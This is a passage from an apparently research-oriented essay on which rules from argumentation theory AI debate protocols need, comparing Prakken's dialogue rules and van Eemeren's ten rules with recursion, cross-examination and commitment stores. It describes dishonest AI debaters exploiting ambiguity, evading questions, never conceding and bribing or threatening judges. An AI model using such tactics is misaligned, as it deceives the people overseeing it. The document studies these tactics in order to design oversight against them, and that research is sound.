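- **Allowed:** "The snow cracked two beams." This attacks P5, which goes out. Neither answer to "why?" now stands, so O2 is in and the opening claim is out.

The barred attack may be true, but it targets an argument that the proponent has abandoned. If the proponent replied to O4 that the panels could go on the new wing after all, P3 would be in again and the age of the rating would become relevant.

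Under the strict version of the rule, players keep the turn until they have changed the status of the opening claim in their favour, and then they must stop. A weaker version lets a player make several attacks in one turn, as long as each adds a new way for that player to win or removes one of the other side's. This suits parliamentary debates, where speakers can't answer each point immediately. But if the opponent attacks in three places, the proponent has to answer all three to change the claim's status back.

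Many older systems keep a discussion focused by allowing only one reply to each move. Under that restriction, the proponent in the warehouse dispute could not have made P5 and would have lost for choosing a poor argument first. Prakken's rule keeps the discussion focused without penalising such mistakes.

The rule applies to the structure of a dialogue, not its content, so Prakken's example "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" might well count as relevant. The payback period would pass for the same reason if the proponent offered it as an answer to "why?". The opponent would have to attack the argument by pointing out that it doesn't support the claim. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's fourth rule forbids such arguments outright, but someone still has to recognise them.

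The requirement to name a target also excludes some useful questions. In Prakken's courtroom example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and whether it was the summer holiday, and only then asks whether all students are away in the summer. If the prosecutor had announced the aim at the start, the witness could have prepared an answer.

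### What the formal rules guarantee

Prakken proves that each attacking move in a finite dialogue has exactly one status, so there is always a current winner. A losing player can't avoid defeat by refusing to concede until the other side gets tired. But under the strict version of the relevance rule, whoever has just finished a turn is always ahead. So if time runs out after the opponent has asked "why?", the opponent wins, even if the proponent had a good answer ready.

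The rules don't guarantee that a dialogue will end. Players can learn new facts along the way, and an opponent who wants to stall can challenge the premises of every new argument. Prakken therefore thinks that proofs of termination have limited practical value for realistic dialogues. An ending is easier to guarantee when players choose from a fixed list of arguments. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) uses such a list to decide which of two vehicles has right of way. Players can't repeat a move or use an argument that an earlier move already attacks, so with a finite list they eventually run out of arguments.

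Prakken also proves that the proponent is winning exactly when the premises that have survived challenge justify the opening claim, after taking all the counterarguments into account. The proof assumes that neither player has surrendered anything, since a player can lose by conceding a point unnecessarily. It also assumes that the players have made every counterargument that the stated premises allow. This second assumption is strong, because two premises from different parts of a long dialogue may together refute the opening claim, and the result can be wrong if nobody notices.

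Adding sensible rules can weaken such guarantees. In one of Prakken's examples, the proponent supports a claim with one reason and then with a better one. The opponent responds with an attack that relies on the first reason being false. The proponent could defeat this attack by accepting that the first reason is false and showing that this doesn't matter, but a rule against contradicting one's own commitments prevents it. The proponent can't withdraw the first reason either, because the relevance rule bars moves that don't affect who is winning. The opponent therefore wins, although the stated premises favour the proponent.

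None of this shows that the premises are true, and a false premise that nobody challenges counts as much as a true one. Raymond and colleagues add a separate check that lets a vehicle argue that it is an ambulance only if a program confirms it. This works for facts that a program can look up, but it would be much harder to write a program that checks whether snow cracked the beams of a roof.

### Why good moves are hard to find

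A player with good arguments also has to choose which ones to use, because the other side can build on anything the player says. In *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018) give the example of a murder suspect whose identity card turned up at the scene. He says that someone had stolen it. He later says that he was at a certain facility at the time of the murder. The prosecutor replies that nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so the alibi contradicts his claim that the card was stolen.

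Two small examples from the same paper show that a player can win by saying less in one case and by saying more in another. In both, the players agree on the facts *a*, *d* and *f*, and the proponent wants to establish *b*. The logic accepts neither a statement nor its denial if the arguments for each are equally good.

| The proponent can argue | The opponent can argue | What wins for the proponent |
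|---|---|---|
| *a*, so *b*; *d*, so *c*; *c*, so *b* | *c*, so *e*; *e* and *f*, so not *b* | Only "*a*, so *b*" |
| *a*, so *b*; *d*, so not *c* | *f*, so *c*; *c* and *d*, so not *b* | Both arguments |

In the top row, the opponent needs *c* and can get it only from the proponent, who should therefore not mention it. In the bottom row, the opponent can argue for *c* without help, so the proponent has to dispute it.

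If each player knew all the other's arguments, they could calculate who would win, and the game would be over in one move. Governatori and colleagues study the more realistic case in which each player has private arguments. They prove that deciding which of these to use in a given turn is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Once the arguments have been stated, however, a computer can quickly work out what follows from them.

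The result describes the hardest cases and doesn't show how common they are. A player with 20 private arguments has about a million possible selections, which a computer could test one by one. With 100 arguments, there are about 10<sup>30</sup>, so a player who has a winning selection may never find it.

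## Which of those rules AI debate needs, has or lacks

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst wrote their ten rules for people who want to resolve a disagreement. The rules of an AI debate have to lead the judge to the right answer even when one debater is trying to prevent that. Some of the ten rules may be useless in an AI debate, so a designer needs a way to tell which are worth adopting.

### Three tests of necessity

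A rule is necessary for an AI debate if it passes three tests:

1. Without the rule, a dishonest debater has a winning strategy, meaning one that beats honest play at least half the time.
2. No other rule in the protocol already stops that strategy.
3. A judge or a program can tell when a debater breaks the rule.

Under the first test, a rule matters if removing it creates an equilibrium, or stable pair of strategies, with wrong answers. This test follows from how Brown-Cohen and colleagues define success. A protocol sets up a game between the debaters, and it succeeds if every equilibrium of that game leads to the correct answer on almost all questions.

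One dishonest strategy that wins without a rule is enough to show that the rule is needed. It is harder to show that a rule is unnecessary, because even if every strategy tested loses, an untested one might win. A proof can cover every strategy, but only under its own assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that in their protocol, honest play is each debater's best choice on every question, whatever the other debater does. That protocol has no ban on irrelevant remarks, no duty to withdraw a claim and no referee, so none of these is necessary where the proof applies. But Alice can only list subclaims there and mark each one true or false, so she can't change the subject, and we can infer little from the proof about debates in ordinary prose.

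Whether a rule passes the second test depends on the rest of the protocol. If two rules stop the same strategy, a designer can drop either one but not both. The table therefore assesses the ten rules for a protocol that already has the main devices from earlier sections: recursion, the standing question about whether a round's claims support the answer, cross-examination, payments for choosing the next claim, and a limit on sensitivity. The entries rest on arguments and examples, because nobody has run this protocol with and without each rule.

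| Rule | Nearest counterpart in AI debate | Can a liar win if both are missing? | Does the counterpart do the work? | Who can enforce the rule itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Equal turns and a free choice of answer | Yes | Yes, unless the designer assigns the answers | A program |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Supporting claims and the limit on sensitivity | Yes | Partly | A program for missing support, a judge for weak support |
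| 3. Standpoint | Objections tied to a written claim | Yes | Yes | A program for the wording, a judge for the meaning |
| 4. Relevance | Recursion | Yes | Yes, if the honest debater can find the flaw | A judge |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | The standing question | Yes | Mostly | A judge |
| 6. Starting point | Claims that both debaters accept | Yes | Yes, if acceptance is explicit | A program, from a record |
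| 7. Validity | The standing question | Yes | Yes | A judge, or a program for formal logic |
| 8. Argument scheme | Objections to a claim or a step | Yes | Only if the judge understands the objection | A judge |
| 9. Concluding | Payments, a limit on rounds and the verdict | Yes | For ending the debate, but not for withdrawing claims | A program for the ending, a judge for the rest |
| 10. Language use | Cross-examination | Yes | Yes, for debaters that a program can copy | Nobody, if it bans all ambiguity |

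By the first test, AI debate needs something that serves the purpose of each of the ten rules. But most of the rules fail the second test, because the protocol already has another mechanism that serves the same purpose. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules forbid bad moves, whereas recursion and cross-examination allow them but prevent the debater from gaining anything by them. This suits AI debate better because nobody has to catch a bad move as it happens.

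### The rules compared

#### Freedom

Software gives each debater its turns, so neither can silence the other. The designer is more likely to break this rule, by assigning the answers the debaters must defend. *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025), a four-week project by one person on a training course, used logic puzzles whose answer was "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". In one condition, the two debaters had to defend the two wrong answers, and the judges were never right. Designers who assign answers should make sure one of those answers is correct, which they can do only if they already know which answer is correct.

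#### Relevance and recursion

In the warehouse dispute, rule 4 would bar a debater from saying that the panels pay for themselves within six years. Recursion allows the remark, but if the next round is about the load on the old roof, the debater can't win that round with it. The judge still has to recognise that the payback period is irrelevant to the load, but that is easier when the load is the only subject.

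Recursive debate is less forgiving than Prakken's relevance rule. In the example in the previous section, the proponent gave up on the load rating and argued from last winter's snow instead. Prakken's rule allows this because the new argument changes who is winning. In a recursive debate, a debater that relied only on the load rating and lost that point would lose the debate, even if the roof was strong enough. Letting debaters replace a failed argument would protect an honest debater that chose badly, but it would also let a liar abandon each argument as soon as the opponent exposed it. To prevent this, Irving and colleagues wanted one exposed flaw to decide the debate. Prakken's rule would therefore remove a protection that AI debate relies on.

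#### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Rule 10 fails the third test if it forbids all ambiguity, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too. Barnes and colleagues tried several formal styles of argument and also had debaters commit to claims in advance. In each of these stricter formats, the dishonest debater committed to a sentence and later chose what it meant. A commitment store records sentences, so it would have had the same weakness. Cross-examination also fixes what the sentences mean.

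Kovařík and Carey still regard commitments as critical to the success of debate. In their example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. The debate continues until one of them contradicts its own answer or an earlier commitment, or makes a claim about a single pixel. To model such debates, Kovařík and Carey call for effect rules, Prakken's term for rules on how each statement changes a speaker's commitments.

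#### Unstated premises and invalid steps

Suppose a debater cites the 150-kilogram rating and says nothing about where the panels would go. The rating is correct, so the opponent has no false claim to dispute, but can still ask whether the rating shows that the roof can carry the panels. The first debater must then either claim falsely that the panels would go on the new wing or fail to connect the rating to its answer. This standing question serves the same purpose as rule 5 without requiring anyone to decide what a debater was assuming. It also exposes invalid steps, which rule 7 covers.

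#### Agreed claims

Under the OpenAI rules, judges could rely on any claim that both debaters accepted. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes more permissive rules for software agents that give advice together. Each agent has a commitment store, and a shared agreement store lists whatever is in at least two agents' stores. Agents are assumed to commit to every statement they don't explicitly challenge.

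That assumption saves time among agents who want the same result, but it would be dangerous in an AI debate. A dishonest debater could make 20 claims to an opponent with room to challenge only five, and the other 15 would count as agreed. The store is useful only if a claim needs the opponent's explicit acceptance to enter it. A program could then check the store whenever a debater says that "we all accept" something.

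#### Burden of proof and sensitivity

Rule 2 specifies who has to give an argument but not how fragile that argument may be. One of the physics debates at OpenAI shows why this matters. The question was whether water would squirt farther from one of two pipes, and Barnes wrote both sides. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side replied with Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and concluded that one pipe had higher pressure and squirted farther. Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

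The dishonest side had met its burden of proof under rule 2 by giving an argument when its opponent asked for one, and the honest side had met its burden too. The judge might have found the point about perpetual motion simpler and more convincing, but Barnes and colleagues did not want verdicts to depend on comparing two whole arguments about an unfamiliar subject.

A limit on sensitivity requires a debater to show that its conclusion could survive a few mistakes, which rule 2 does not. The rules in the previous section include no such limit. It would help only partly here, because both arguments depend on every step being correct, so the limit would treat them alike.

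#### Ending the debate

Rule 9 sets out when a party should give way but doesn't enforce it. AI debate can't rely on goodwill, so it limits the number of rounds, penalizes debaters for prolonging the dispute, and has a judge name the winner. In van Eemeren's terms, this settles the disagreement without resolving it. That is enough for training, which can use the verdict whether or not the loser agrees with it.

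### What has no clear counterpart

#### A duty to withdraw a defeated claim

Many experiments require debaters to defend their position rather than withdraw it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* forbids debaters to "concede or abandon" their assigned statement and requires them to argue for it until the end. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* also assigns each debater an answer, but its prompt lists "willingness to adopt valid opponent points" among the judge's priorities, along with penalties for repetition and unsupported claims. The prompt introduces all these incentives together, so a good result would not show which of them helped.

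The OpenAI rules contain part of a duty to withdraw. They don't require a debater to concede an objection, but if it does, the objection becomes part of its own argument, and the debater can't later argue as though nobody had raised the point.

Under recursion, such an obligation would probably fail the first test. If a debater keeps defending a false claim, its opponent can make that claim the subject of the next round and win there. In free text, the obligation might pass, because a liar can repeat a refuted claim until the judge forgets the refutation. But someone would have to decide whether the opponent had refuted the claim. If the debaters decide, the liar will never concede, and if the judge decides, it has to rule after every exchange and may get those rulings wrong too.

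#### A referee for procedural violations

Software can enforce word limits and check quotations, but the judge has to notice when a reply dodges the question while also trying to follow the argument.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that it could be harder to judge than the original question. A referee would face the same difficulty. Suppose a dishonest tactic wins 60% of debates. If a referee catches it half the time and makes the offender lose, the tactic wins only 30%. If the referee also wrongly penalises the honest debater in 20% of debates, and the judge decides whenever the referee has penalised both debaters or neither, the tactic wins 40%. The benefit of a referee shrinks as wrongful penalties increase, and debaters would learn in training to provoke them.

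The judge is clearly the wrong one to rely on for policing bribes and threats aimed at the judge. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater might try these, and that they can work even if the debater could never carry out the promise or threat. A judge who believes a threat has a reason not to punish it. A filter that removed such passages before the judge read them would pass the second test, because none of the other devices does this. It would pass the third only if it were harder to fool than the judge.

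### Whether to import more rules

One argument against adding rules is that debaters and judges can already punish distractions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) instructs debaters that their objections may point out "falsehoods, weak reasoning or irrelevant arguments". If a debater changes the subject, its opponent can therefore object, and a sensible judge will count the change of subject against the debater.

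Extra roles also complicate self-play and the proofs about it, most of which assume exactly two players. A referee that learns alongside the debaters would need its own reward, and if that reward came from the judge's approval, the referee would learn to please the judge. These problems don't apply to a fixed program that counts words or keeps a list of accepted claims, because it isn't a player.

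Any rule can also produce bad verdicts when a judge applies it too strictly. *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* examined 37 cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged wrongly and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku judged correctly. In 11 of them, Sonnet had rejected a valid argument because a step lacked a verified quotation, even when that step followed from verified facts. The author classified the cases alone, so the count is rough. A dishonest debater could exploit this strictness by demanding a quotation for every inference.

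The case for adding rules rests mainly on the 2019 experiments. Debaters could object to evasion, but the dishonest debater still often got away with it, because each objection used up space and gave that debater another chance to reply with something irrelevant. The team made progress only after it changed which claims could decide the debate.

These arguments conflict less than they seem. The 2019 results show that free text needs more structure, while the objections apply mostly to rules that require someone to label a move irrelevant, evasive or unfair. Recursion and cross-examination add structure without such labels. Designers should therefore prefer rules that change what a debater can gain over rules that forbid a kind of behaviour.

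### The dispute over competitive debate

Competitive debating is another source of rules, but people who have done both competitive and AI debate disagree about its value. In 2026, a former policy debater proposed online that AI debate should borrow more from it, starting with the ban on new arguments in closing speeches. The proposal also suggested using a separate AI agent for each speaker and judge, each trained for its role. Operators could rerun a round with the sides swapped, and give debaters a set amount of private reasoning to match the preparation time that human teams share. American high schools alone have nine competitive formats, and the former debater thought that decades of refinement had made them worth studying.

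Two experienced debaters who had worked on AI debate said that human formats teach more about how debate fails than about how to fix it. One, who had won a major international parliamentary-style tournament, recalled that speakers picked up phrases such as "structural reasons" and misused them, or talked very fast, because judges rewarded it. He had seen something similar in his own experiments with AI debaters. He added that current models agree too readily to be natural opponents, but that training them to be aggressive might spoil their behaviour elsewhere. He also thought extra roles and rules would need a strong justification, because they make self-play harder to analyse.

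The other had competed in Lincoln-Douglas debate, an American format with one speaker on each side. He thought that the most competitive formats had decayed until almost nothing was fixed except the two sides, the speaking times and the announced topic, and that debaters often avoided even the topic. He also objected that human debaters present their whole case in their opening speeches, which would rule out the very large arguments AI debate is meant for.

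The former policy debater agreed with much of this, including the point about large arguments, but replied that a flaw in a game can be a reason to refine its rules instead of returning to simpler ones. He also suggested comparing a policy-style protocol with a simpler one.

The replies are testimony from people who know the formats well, and neither side offered a controlled comparison. The decay of the competitive formats also supports the third test. A clock can enforce speaking times, but a duty to address the topic depends on judges being willing to enforce it. According to the replies, that duty often lapsed under years of pressure, while the speaking times survived. A designer who borrows from human debate should expect the same to happen to any rule that relies only on judges' willingness to enforce it.

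Some researchers already borrow the outline of these formats. Liu and colleagues built debates from detective stories, in which one AI debater accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Each side reconstructs the scene, then presents arguments, then gives a rebuttal, in three speeches modelled partly on Lincoln-Douglas and Public Forum debate. They found that presentation can shift verdicts even in debates with these stages, so the stages alone don't prevent it. Because every debate had them, the experiment can't show whether they reduced the effect.

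### Argumentation theory in work with language models

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, implemented Prakken's 2006 system for persuasion dialogues in software. Debaters write up to five ordinary sentences per turn. A language model sorts each sentence into one of six moves: claiming, asking why, giving a reason, questioning, conceding and retracting. The program restricts which moves can answer which, and updates each debater's commitments. A debater loses by accepting the opponent's original claim or withdrawing its own. The debate is a draw if neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part.

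Thirteen students and nine AI systems, built from three language models, held 192 debates about the role of government in health care, immigration and welfare. The researchers ranked the 22 debaters by their results. They made a second ranking by asking 3,234 people to compare short excerpts and say which speaker was more persuasive.

| Debater | Rank by readers' opinions | Rank by debate results |
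|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with helper agents and retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 with helper agents and retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Best student by debate results | 15 | 1 |

All nine AI systems placed above every student when ranked by readers' opinions, but five of the top ten debaters by results were students. The two rankings disagreed on the order of about 38% of all pairs of debaters, while unrelated rankings would disagree on about half. Robinson and colleagues conclude that sounding persuasive and arguing well are different skills. This matters for AI debate because training rewards whatever persuades the judge.

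The debate results are a doubtful measure of how well the models argued, however, because each model decided for itself whether it had lost. A model that conceded easily would rank low even if its arguments were good, and one that never conceded could do no worse than draw. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also did not test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. Models trained on these results would probably learn never to concede, so someone other than the debaters needs to enforce a duty to withdraw.

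The experiment shows that a program can keep a commitment store for debates in ordinary language, which bears on the third test. It doesn't test whether any rule is necessary, because every debate used the same rules. The political topic also has no answer key, so even removing a rule could not have shown whether it helped the correct side win.

Musi and colleagues propose AI systems that help people think critically, and give as an example a prompt for four "parrots". One questions the user's starting points, one rebuts arguments, one offers alternatives and one points out fallacies. In the sample dialogue with Claude 3.7, the parrot that points out fallacies told a child that "all my friends have new smartphones" was an appeal to popularity. This resembles what a referee would do, but a model may follow such roles loosely. The prompt asked for all four parrots to speak, and Llama 3.1 used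 only two in its short sample. Musi and colleagues present the dialogues as illustrations and don't measure whether anyone reasoned better.

In *Elenchus* (2026), a language model questions a person's position and brings out consequences that the person had not considered. The person decides which inferences hold, and the exchange produces a structured record of the position instead of a verdict. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses methods from argumentation theory to evaluate language models as judges. Neither paper tests whether removing a rule lets a dishonest debater win.

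The missing experiment would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers would train a dishonest debater on questions with known answers, once under the full rules and once with one rule removed, and record how often the honest side wins each time. Recursion and an explicit record of accepted claims would be good rules to test first, because a program can run both without adding a player to the game.
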